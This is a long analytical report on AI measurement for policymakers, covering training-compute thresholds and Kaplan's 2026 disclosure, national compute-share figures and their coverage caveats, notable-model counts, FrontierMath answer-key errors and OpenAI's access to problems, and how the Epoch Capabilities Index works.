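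Recommending a threshold would have conflicted with Epoch's rule against policy advice, but its data may still have influenced the choice. In 2023 its database was the main public source of compute estimates, so anyone who wanted to know which models a threshold would cover would probably have looked there. Epoch estimated that GPT-4, then the leading model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU's threshold is just below that estimate, so the law would cover GPT-4. The American threshold is five times the estimate, so the order would cover only the next generation of models. Both thresholds are round powers of ten, which suggests a political choice made with rough data available.

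RAND's part in the 2023 order is better documented. Politico reported in December 2023, partly from a recording of an internal RAND meeting, that RAND staff had helped draft the order and had advanced provisions that included the reporting requirements for the most powerful models. It also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics saw a conflict of interest because the requirements matched the funder's concern with catastrophic risks. They thought this concern distracted from harms that AI was already causing. RAND's spokesperson did not dispute that its staff had worked on the order, and said that RAND exists to research important topics and share its findings with policymakers.

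The criticism and the reply can both be true. Governments routinely ask RAND for help, and a funder that pays for expertise on one kind of risk makes experts on that risk more likely to be available when an order is being written. This does not show that RAND chose 10^26, or that different funding would have changed the number. An official who relies on RAND's technical advice should still know who paid for the program that produced it.

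### How many models are above the line

By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The first was GPT-4, in March 2023, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. Epoch's database now has more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, so the threshold covers roughly one in a hundred. The number of models above the threshold is an estimate, because it includes models whose developers never disclosed their compute.

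Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework. A regulator with enough staff to examine 30 models could face three to ten times as many in three and a half years, without any change in the law. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, so the workload would stay nearly constant.

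In late 2026, training compute became part of a dispute over federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks said that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, so the rules would burden small developers, who can less easily afford to comply.

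The objection depends on how small those developers are. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the final training run alone costs about $14 million. A developer with that budget has substantial funding, though it may be tiny compared with OpenAI or Google. Sacks's other figure, 10^27 FLOP for leading models, was in doubt within days.

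### Kaplan's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes a further remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

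The statement covers most but not all of the models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models from public clues, points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. But his earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series now looks about four times too high.

Nesov's correction shows how such an error arises. The old guess assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. Nesov now thinks that 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each are more likely. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, the formula becomes

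C ≈ 6 × r × N^2

so any error in the model's size counts twice. The old assumptions give 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10^11)^2, or 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The new ones give 6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10^11)^2, or 7.3 × 10^25. Nesov had inferred the size partly from what Anthropic charges for the model, and that inference required a guess at how efficiently Anthropic's chips run it. On the old assumptions the model is three times above California's line, and on the new ones it is below the line, yet no outsider can observe any of the inputs that changed.

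Number format also makes compute totals ambiguous. Recent chips can perform at least twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the 2023 order and California's law count every operation equally, whatever its number format. Two developers could therefore train similar models on similar hardware and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

Kaplan's figures are also hard to reconcile with the trend. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, some 50 times Kaplan's ceiling for most Claude models. There may be larger undisclosed runs, but Nesov expects even Anthropic's next and biggest model to take only about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The simplest explanation is that individual training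 runs have grown more slowly at some leading companies while their models have continued to improve. In 2025, for example, Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The disclosure means that some of the most capable models on the market are probably not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would remain subject to the law as long as at least one of its models is above the threshold, but duties that apply to each new frontier model would not extend to its models below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of those models, though how many is uncertain because Kaplan gave only an upper bound on their training compute.

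Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the figures. A figure that a developer reports to a regulator would also be unverified unless the regulator had the power to inspect records.

### Why the same compute buys more

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Developers find better model designs, better training data and better training methods, so they need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose that a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP today:

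| Time from now | Compute for the same capability |
|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 15 months | 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After 15 months, a developer could match today's model with a tenth of the compute and stay just within the EU's threshold. After three years, the training run would use less than 1/200 of the compute needed to meet California's threshold.

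The rate is uncertain. An earlier Epoch study, from 2024, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. In the little over three years between the 2023 order and Kaplan's post, methods would have become about 25 times more efficient at the slower rate and about 260 times at the faster one. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 might therefore match one that would have taken between 2.5 × 10^27 and 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 methods. On either estimate, the threshold now exempts models far more capable than any that existed when officials chose it.

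CNAS, a Washington think tank, similarly projects that the cost of training a model of a given capability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. That is more conservative than the sixfold estimate for algorithms alone, even though it includes cheaper hardware.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help mainly in large training runs. In its invented example, a change in model design saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A gain that a frontier company measures on its own models may therefore be unavailable to a developer with a thousandth of the budget. This gives a compute threshold some protection against very small runs, but little against runs only a few times below it.

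When the EU was drafting the AI Act, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. More pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, training data generated by other models, and distillation from larger models. These methods can use a lot of compute that rules often don't count.

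Distillation shows the problem most clearly. A company might spend 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then use its outputs to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^25. If the law counts only the second run, the smaller model falls below California's threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a model well above it. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may have been distilled from Mythos. The clause on distilled models in New York's original bill would have addressed such cases.

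### Compute as a first filter

The best case for a compute threshold gives it a limited role. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that governments should use compute to identify models that may be risky, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what to require of them. It also argues that regulators should update the threshold and combine it with other measures. On this view, the threshold works like the income level above which a tax office looks more closely at a return. It will sometimes pick out the wrong models, but this does little harm if the only consequences are a notification and a test.

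Training compute is suitable as a legal threshold because developers have to plan it in advance. A company that books tens of thousands of chips for three months knows roughly how many operations it will perform, so it can notify a regulator before training begins. A capability test cannot give that warning. Inspectors can also check a developer's report against its chip purchases and electricity use. A compute threshold exempts nearly every university, start-up and hobbyist without further assessment.

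Kaplan's disclosure weakens this case but doesn't refute it. A filter can tolerate some false alarms, but missing dangerous models is more serious, and efficiency gains make that more likely every year. Regulators would have to lower the threshold about sixfold a year to keep covering the same level of capability, but raise it as training runs grow to keep the number of covered models manageable. Lowering it sixfold a year would have brought the 2023 threshold of 10^26 down to about 4 × 10^23 by now, low enough to cover a great many ordinary models. One threshold can't keep identifying both the largest current models and every model with a certain ability, so legislators have to decide which it is for.

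The problem is more serious for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN argues that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train dangerous ones, or may be soon. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. That would occupy 10,000 H100s for most of a year, which would be hard but far from impossible to hide.

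Executive Order 14409 measures capabilities directly instead of using compute as a proxy. A model that can break into networks is covered even if it was trained with little compute. But the test is classified, so outsiders can't tell where the threshold is or whether it has moved. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline.

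AI companies have also proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to push their loss below certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. However, Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss gains from that stage, as would a limit on pretraining compute.

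California may come to rely less on its threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, treats which companies the law should cover as one of the main choices still open. A week later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed going further, with baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

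Regulators could also base a threshold on the developer instead of the model, as California's revenue test already does in part. In the Epoch data insight *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that. The rest pays for experiments, data generation, other models and service to customers. A threshold based on a company's total computing would cover Anthropic however efficient its training runs became, but it would also cover companies that use just as many chips to run models that someone else trained.

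## Comparing countries by computing power and number of models

Officials also add up computing power by country to judge who is ahead in AI. They most often cite the figure that the United States has about 74% of the world's AI computing power. This figure comes from an Epoch dataset that covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the global total and describes where the machines were in May 2025. Another popular comparison, also based on Epoch data, is the number of "notable" AI models from each country.

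### How researchers found the supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 systems that began running between 2019 and early 2025. It defines an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. By March 2025, that threshold was equivalent to about 2,000 H100 chips.

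No government or company publishes a full list of such systems, so the researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 Cluster", searching the whole period 12 days at a time. They used a language model to extract about 2,500 possible systems from more than 20,000 websites, and people then checked the results. The researchers added machines from the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and from Epoch's database of notable models. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The researchers removed planned systems, possible duplicates, doubtful entries and machines that didn't meet the definition, which left 470 of the 825 entries.

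This method mostly finds clusters that their owners choose to announce, so the dataset includes about 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers and like to publicize successful projects, whereas Google uses its own chips internally and has little reason to describe each cluster. The dataset includes less than 4% of Google's own chips and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

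Pilz and colleagues estimated their dataset's coverage by comparing its totals with outside figures. The dataset contained 9 to 13% of the AI chips that manufacturers had produced, and 14 to 16% of the chips that eight large companies reportedly owned. It also contained 10 to 20% of the computing power that the market research firm IDC estimated for China.

The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China had 15%. Colossus, the xAI supercomputer in Memphis, could perform 2.0 × 10^20 operations a second, slightly more than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. Without it, the American share would have been about 70%.

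### What happened to "in our dataset"

Epoch AI first published the 74% figure on its website in June 2025. It put the American share at 74.5%, China's at 14.1% and the European Union's at 4.8%, and warned below the chart that a country's true share could easily differ by five or more percentage points. But Epoch's opening sentence called the result a share of "global" performance and left out the words "in our dataset", before any government had used the figure.

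*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff note published in October 2025, labels its chart of computing capacity well. The text under the chart describes the capacity as "observed" and gives the data's coverage as 10 to 20%. The main text omits both details where it describes the United States as "controlling an estimated 74 percent of global high-end AI compute". Someone who reads only the main text will also miss two caveats in an appendix, where Haag calls indicators of China's high-end compute unreliable and adds that chip smuggling may cause analysts to underestimate it.

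The numbers behind Haag's chart also don't match the sentence. The Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025) lists 1.12 × 10^21 operations a second for the United States and 3.59 × 10^20 for China in July 2025. Dividing each by the total for all countries gives 64% and 21%, not 74% and 14%. The Chinese total is almost twice the one Pilz and colleagues published for March, while the American total is only about a quarter higher. The most likely explanation is that Federal Reserve staff kept some clusters that Epoch filters out. If so, the difference in filtering changed the American share by ten percentage points, twice the error Epoch had warned about.

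In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers wrote that the United States "has about 74 percent of the world's compute capacity for AI", a figure it took directly from Epoch. It put the coverage estimate in the small print under a chart and did not use the word "observed". The Council cites Haag's note for investment figures but not for this one, so the omission probably did not come from the Federal Reserve. In April the White House repeated the Council's sentence in the 2026 Economic Report of the President, when the figure was almost a year old.

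The bank MUFG also uses the number in a newsletter page, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). The page credits Epoch and the Federal Reserve and dates the data to 2025–26, but its source line gives no coverage estimate. It also limits the claim to "frontier" compute, although the dataset includes many university and government machines.

| Source | Wording of the American share | Coverage estimate |
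|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | "about 75% of total performance in our dataset" | In the summary and under the charts |
| Epoch AI | "about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance" | In the notes below the chart |
| Haag | "74 percent of global high-end AI compute" | Under the chart |
| Council of Economic Advisers | "74 percent of the world's compute capacity for AI" | Under the chart |
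| White House | The same | Under the chart |
| MUFG | "about 75% of global frontier AI compute" | Not in the source line |

An accurate version takes one sentence: in a dataset that covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, about three-quarters of the capacity was in the United States in May 2025. A second Federal Reserve (2026) note, from February, comes close to this. Under its data table, staff describe the figures as the sum of the clusters that Epoch reported and repeat the 10 to 20% coverage estimate.

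### How uneven coverage changes the share

Low coverage does not in itself make a share wrong. If Epoch had found exactly 15% of the capacity in every country, its percentages would be correct. They go wrong when coverage differs between countries. A country's true capacity is its observed capacity, O, divided by the fraction of it that the dataset covers, c. The true American share is therefore

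(O_US / c_US) / (O_US / c_US + O_China / c_China + O_other / c_other)

Epoch's observed shares are 74.5 for the United States, 14.1 for China and 11.4 for all other countries. Suppose that the dataset covers 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of the rest. The three terms are then 372.5, 141 and 76, and the American share is 372.5 out of 589.5, or 63%. Other combinations give very different results:

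| Coverage of the US | Coverage of China | Coverage elsewhere | True US share | True Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 74.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 63% | 24% |
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 84% | 8% |
| 15% | 20% | 5% | 62% | 9% |

In the second and third rows, coverage stays within Epoch's range of 10 to 20% for every country, yet the American share differs by 21 percentage points. The last row uses Epoch's rough estimates for large American companies and China, and assumes that the dataset misses most of the capacity elsewhere. Epoch did not assess its coverage of other countries, so nobody knows whether that assumption is realistic.

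The finding that the United States has more than half of total computing capacity is much more certain than the 74% estimate. It would be false only if the dataset covered the rest of the world about a third as well as it covers the United States, or worse. The comparison with IDC's figures makes this unlikely for China, which has more than half of the observed capacity outside the United States.

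The dataset is less reliable for changes over time. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, Chinese capacity in the dataset grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's estimate of the true total grew only 1.7-fold. The difference came from better coverage, which rose from 10% to 20%. The dataset also shows China's share climbing to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falling, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether this is real or an artifact of missing data, so the decline is not reliable evidence for ministers that export controls worked.

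Outsiders can't easily check the Chinese entries. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the dataset, leaves out the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications to one significant figure. Epoch does this to protect its sources, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports have disappeared or been replaced with malware. Epoch has also retired the dataset and now directs readers to a newer one on large data centers, so officials who still cite the 74% figure are using a discontinued series.

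### Location, ownership and use

Epoch's figure describes where the machines are, while the word "controlling" suggests power over them. Epoch is partly to blame for the confusion because, in a summary quoted by Human Progress, it described the United States as "owning about 75% of total computing power in our dataset".

The difference will matter more as American companies build abroad. Epoch's data includes Stargate UAE, a planned cluster in Abu Dhabi. Epoch lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner and OpenAI as the user, but a chart by location would count the cluster toward the United Arab Emirates' share. Norway ranks fourth in the world by location, ahead of Japan, so the ranking is a poor measure of national strength in AI.

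Epoch AI now measures ownership separately. It estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold and divides them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' reports, so it can include chips that nobody announced as part of a cluster. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% includes these companies' chips in any country, so it is not an update of the 74%, which covers clusters located in the United States, whoever owns them.

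Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For example, Oracle was expected to lease a cluster in Abilene, Texas, to Microsoft, which would lease it to OpenAI. Developers can also rent chips in another country through a cloud service. In September 2026, Epoch added estimates of chip use by five leading developers, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

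An energy ministry planning power lines needs to know where the chips are, but an official assessing which companies can train a large model needs to know who uses the chips. The Council of Economic Advisers confused location with use when it placed the 74% figure under the heading "Adoption and Usage". In the next paragraph, it reports that the United States accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT traffic.

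Installed chips may also go largely unused. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were idle. But operations per second can also understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but runs trained models about as well on some tasks because its memory is fast. Nvidia produced roughly a million H20s, and none are included in the totals behind the 74%.

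The size of the American lead depends heavily on the unit, so a speechwriter could cite reputable sources for very different figures. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the lead is about fivefold in 16-bit operations per second and nearly eightfold in "H100-equivalents", which account for newer chips' speed with 8-bit numbers. In Haag's appendix, the United States has 12 times as many data centers as China but only 1.6 times as many servers.

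### Counting notable models

Epoch classes a model as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognized benchmark, is highly cited, is historically important or is widely used. The number of notable models for a given year can change after publication because citations take time to accumulate and Epoch's staff have to judge what counts as important.

Stanford's AI Index sorts Epoch's list of notable models by country and charts the result. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea.

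The 50 to 30 count compares the number of models from each country, not how well they perform. A policy center at Fudan University treats such counts as a "performance gap", citing 61 American models to 15 Chinese ones in 2023 and 40 to 15 in 2024. It then continues the series with a 2.7% difference between the two countries' best models in 2026, which is a comparison of test results. The number of American models fell by about a third in 2024, but the best American models improved considerably that year.

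A country's lead in the number of models can differ from its lead in quality. Stanford HAI's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), reports the same 2.7% lead for the best American model in March 2026 and adds that the United States still produces more "top-tier" models. "Top-tier" is a stronger term than "notable", since a model can qualify as notable through citations or popularity without being among the best.

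The White House economists used a different count, again under the heading "Performance". They wrote that the United States leads with 154 AI systems "of size about equal to GPT-3", out of 331 worldwide in 2024. The note under their chart gives the actual criterion as training compute above 10^23 FLOP. This is a minimum, so GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, counts the same as a model trained with 1/200 of that compute. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run just above the minimum costs about $140,000, which a well-funded university group could afford. The 331 is also a running total since 2017, although the sentence can be read as the number of models released in 2024.

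The American share of the world's AI models depends on the list used. Pilz and colleagues found that American companies were involved in 338 of the 476 notable models in Epoch's database, or 71%. The share is 47% in the White House's figures and at most 59% in Stanford's count for 2025. The shares differ partly because the lists cover different periods and use different criteria for including models. The rule for counting joint projects also matters, because a model developed by an American and a Chinese organization can count for both countries.

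Counts also depend on how companies divide their work into models and whether they disclose them. Six of the 25 largest Chinese training runs on Epoch's list in March 2025 were for models in Alibaba's Qwen family. They included four successive versions of a model at one size and a variant for programming. A rival that put the same effort into one model would have added only one to China's total. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, that model isn't counted until outsiders learn of it.

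A count is more useful as a sign of how much model development happens in a country. China's total doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, which suggests that Chinese developers were releasing more models that people used or cited, even if a few companies accounted for some of the increase. An official who wants to know how many developers a safety rule would reach could start with Epoch's list and group the models by company. To find out whether China's best model is as good as America's, the official would have to compare the two directly.

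## Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The most direct way to compare two models is to give both the same benchmark and count the questions each gets right. The resulting percentage is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how hard the questions are, whether the answer key is correct, whether a developer has seen the answers, and how close the best models already are to 100%. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's test of research-level mathematics, raised all of these issues in little more than a year.

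### FrontierMath Tier 4

When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

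Models did not become 20 times better at mathematics in those 14 months. A score is only the share of problems in one set that a model solves, and if most of those problems are about equally hard, models that improve enough to solve a few will soon solve nearly all. The early scores were also coarse, since each of the 48 private problems was worth about two percentage points. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but the two sets of six were different.

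The answer key was a bigger problem. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected edition followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share of all FrontierMath problems with such errors at 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

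A wrong answer key can make a correct solution count as wrong. If that had happened with all 19 flawed problems in Tier 4, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about three-fifths of the highest possible score. Not every error has this effect, but some of the jump from 38% to 97.6% probably came from correcting the test. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, so the original scores were more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how well they performed.

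Other hard benchmarks have similar problems. Researchers who audited Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, could confirm only 668 of its 2,500 questions as originally written. On their revised version, models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and commissioned Tier 4 under an arrangement that gives it access no other developer has. It has all 290 private problems in the easier Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions.

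Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI used FrontierMath to present its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of it only then. Critics asked how much of the test OpenAI had and whether it could train on it. Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch also held back a set of problems that OpenAI can't see, and it now publishes the exact counts.

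The held-back problems allow a check for leaked answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not have, the opposite of what memorization would produce. On Tiers 1–3 it did better on the problems OpenAI had, 52% against 42%, but neither difference is statistically significant. Astra's score of 97.6% on the revised tier is more conclusive. That tier has 41 private problems, so Astra missed one and must have solved nearly all the problems OpenAI had never seen.

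Access could still help in a way this comparison can't detect. A developer who knows the style of the problems can write similar ones for training, which would raise its scores on the hidden problems too. That would be an advantage over competitors rather than cheating, but readers could not see it in a ranking.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that outsiders can judge how impressive a given percentage is only from the few public problems, and that the first of these contained a formula that made no sense. Apparently nobody had reported the error to Epoch before the critic did. The problem's author confirmed the mistake and thanked the critic.

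Epoch AI's newest mathematics test, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids several of these weaknesses. *AI in math* describes it as a set of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. However, the score is the percentage of these problems a model solves, which will be even harder for an official to interpret.

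### How the index combines benchmarks

Benchmark saturation makes long-term trends hard to measure. Tests from 2023 can't separate today's models, and the models of 2023 would have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Ho and colleagues set out the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI then launched the index independently in October 2025, with results from more than three dozen benchmarks.

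Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The curve resembles the one METR uses for time horizons, except that Epoch infers difficulty from the models' results instead of from how long people take to complete the tasks.

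Two real benchmarks show what the slope does. WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Difference | 20 points | 47 points |

The same two models look fairly close on one test and far apart on ARC-AGI. A press release that mentions only ARC-AGI would make the newer model seem like a breakthrough.

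Epoch works in the opposite direction, from scores to abilities. Solving the formula for C gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score. Suppose that one model has taken only WeirdML, another only ARC-AGI, and both scored 60%. The logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.405. Dividing it by 0.08 puts the first model at about 150.5, and dividing it by 0.21 puts the second at about 147.3. Equal percentages on equally difficult tests therefore correspond to different abilities, and the method can rank two models that have no test in common.

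Epoch estimates D and α together with every model's ability by finding the values that best fit the whole table of results. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a model doesn't score higher just for being newer or larger.

Scores close to 100% provide little information for estimating a model's ECI. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to a gain of 0.4 ECI points, while a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to more than five, even though a couple of faulty questions could account for the latter rise. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

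### What a score of 166 means

In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported an ECI of 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The scale has no maximum and no natural zero. Epoch set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Argon is 16 points above GPT-5, or four-fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Only differences between index scores are meaningful. Argon's 166 is 11% higher than GPT-5's 150, but this doesn't make Argon 11% better, because the percentage depends on the scale Epoch chose. If Epoch had assigned 0 and 100 to the two models that set the scale, Argon would be at 180 and the same arithmetic would make it 80% better. The formula can convert differences between scores into expected results. On a benchmark where GPT-5 gets 50%, Argon should get about 78% if the slope is as shallow as WeirdML's and about 97% if it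 is as steep as ARC-AGI's. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test because both try to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. The comparison is risky in a briefing because some readers will take 166 for an actual IQ.

A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in. In mid-September GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166. By late October its score was 169, and a score of 166 only tied for fourth place. As with time horizons, an official should compare only scores from the same edition of the index and give that edition's date.

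Small differences between scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. In the September 1 data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These intervals overlap too much to tell which model was better.

A single score also doesn't show which fields a model is good at. Epoch calculates separate indices for some fields. In September, GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics, with 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. A very specialized model can have a low ECI and still be the best in its field. For a ministry buying a coding tool, the software engineering index is more useful than the general score, though it too covers only benchmarks. In October, Astra tied for the highest general score but could not reliably do Epoch's office work to Epoch's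 standards.

Problems with the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers may publish only their best results, a bias Epoch reduces by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Epoch has no similar remedy when developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and it acknowledges that the index will overestimate some models as a result.

A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how the scale would keep working once models saturate its current benchmarks, since the index left out everything before 2023 and so had not been tested across such a change. Epoch later used older benchmarks to extend the data back to the end of 2021, and the ranking hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th place to 102nd. This result is encouraging, but future benchmarks may not overlap as well with present ones.

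### Months behind the frontier

Officials can understand and plan with a gap in months more easily than a gap of eight ECI points. Epoch calculates this gap in months most often for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The gap matters for security because a government can't recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The day's gap was the time since that date.

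The result depends heavily on how Epoch defined "not significantly better". Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time, so a model could qualify while probably still being worse. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher score, the gap grew to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Six or seven months is closer to what most readers will understand by "behind".

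Even that estimate of the gap may be too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates from private benchmarks that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower a model's scores, so hosting may explain part of this difference.

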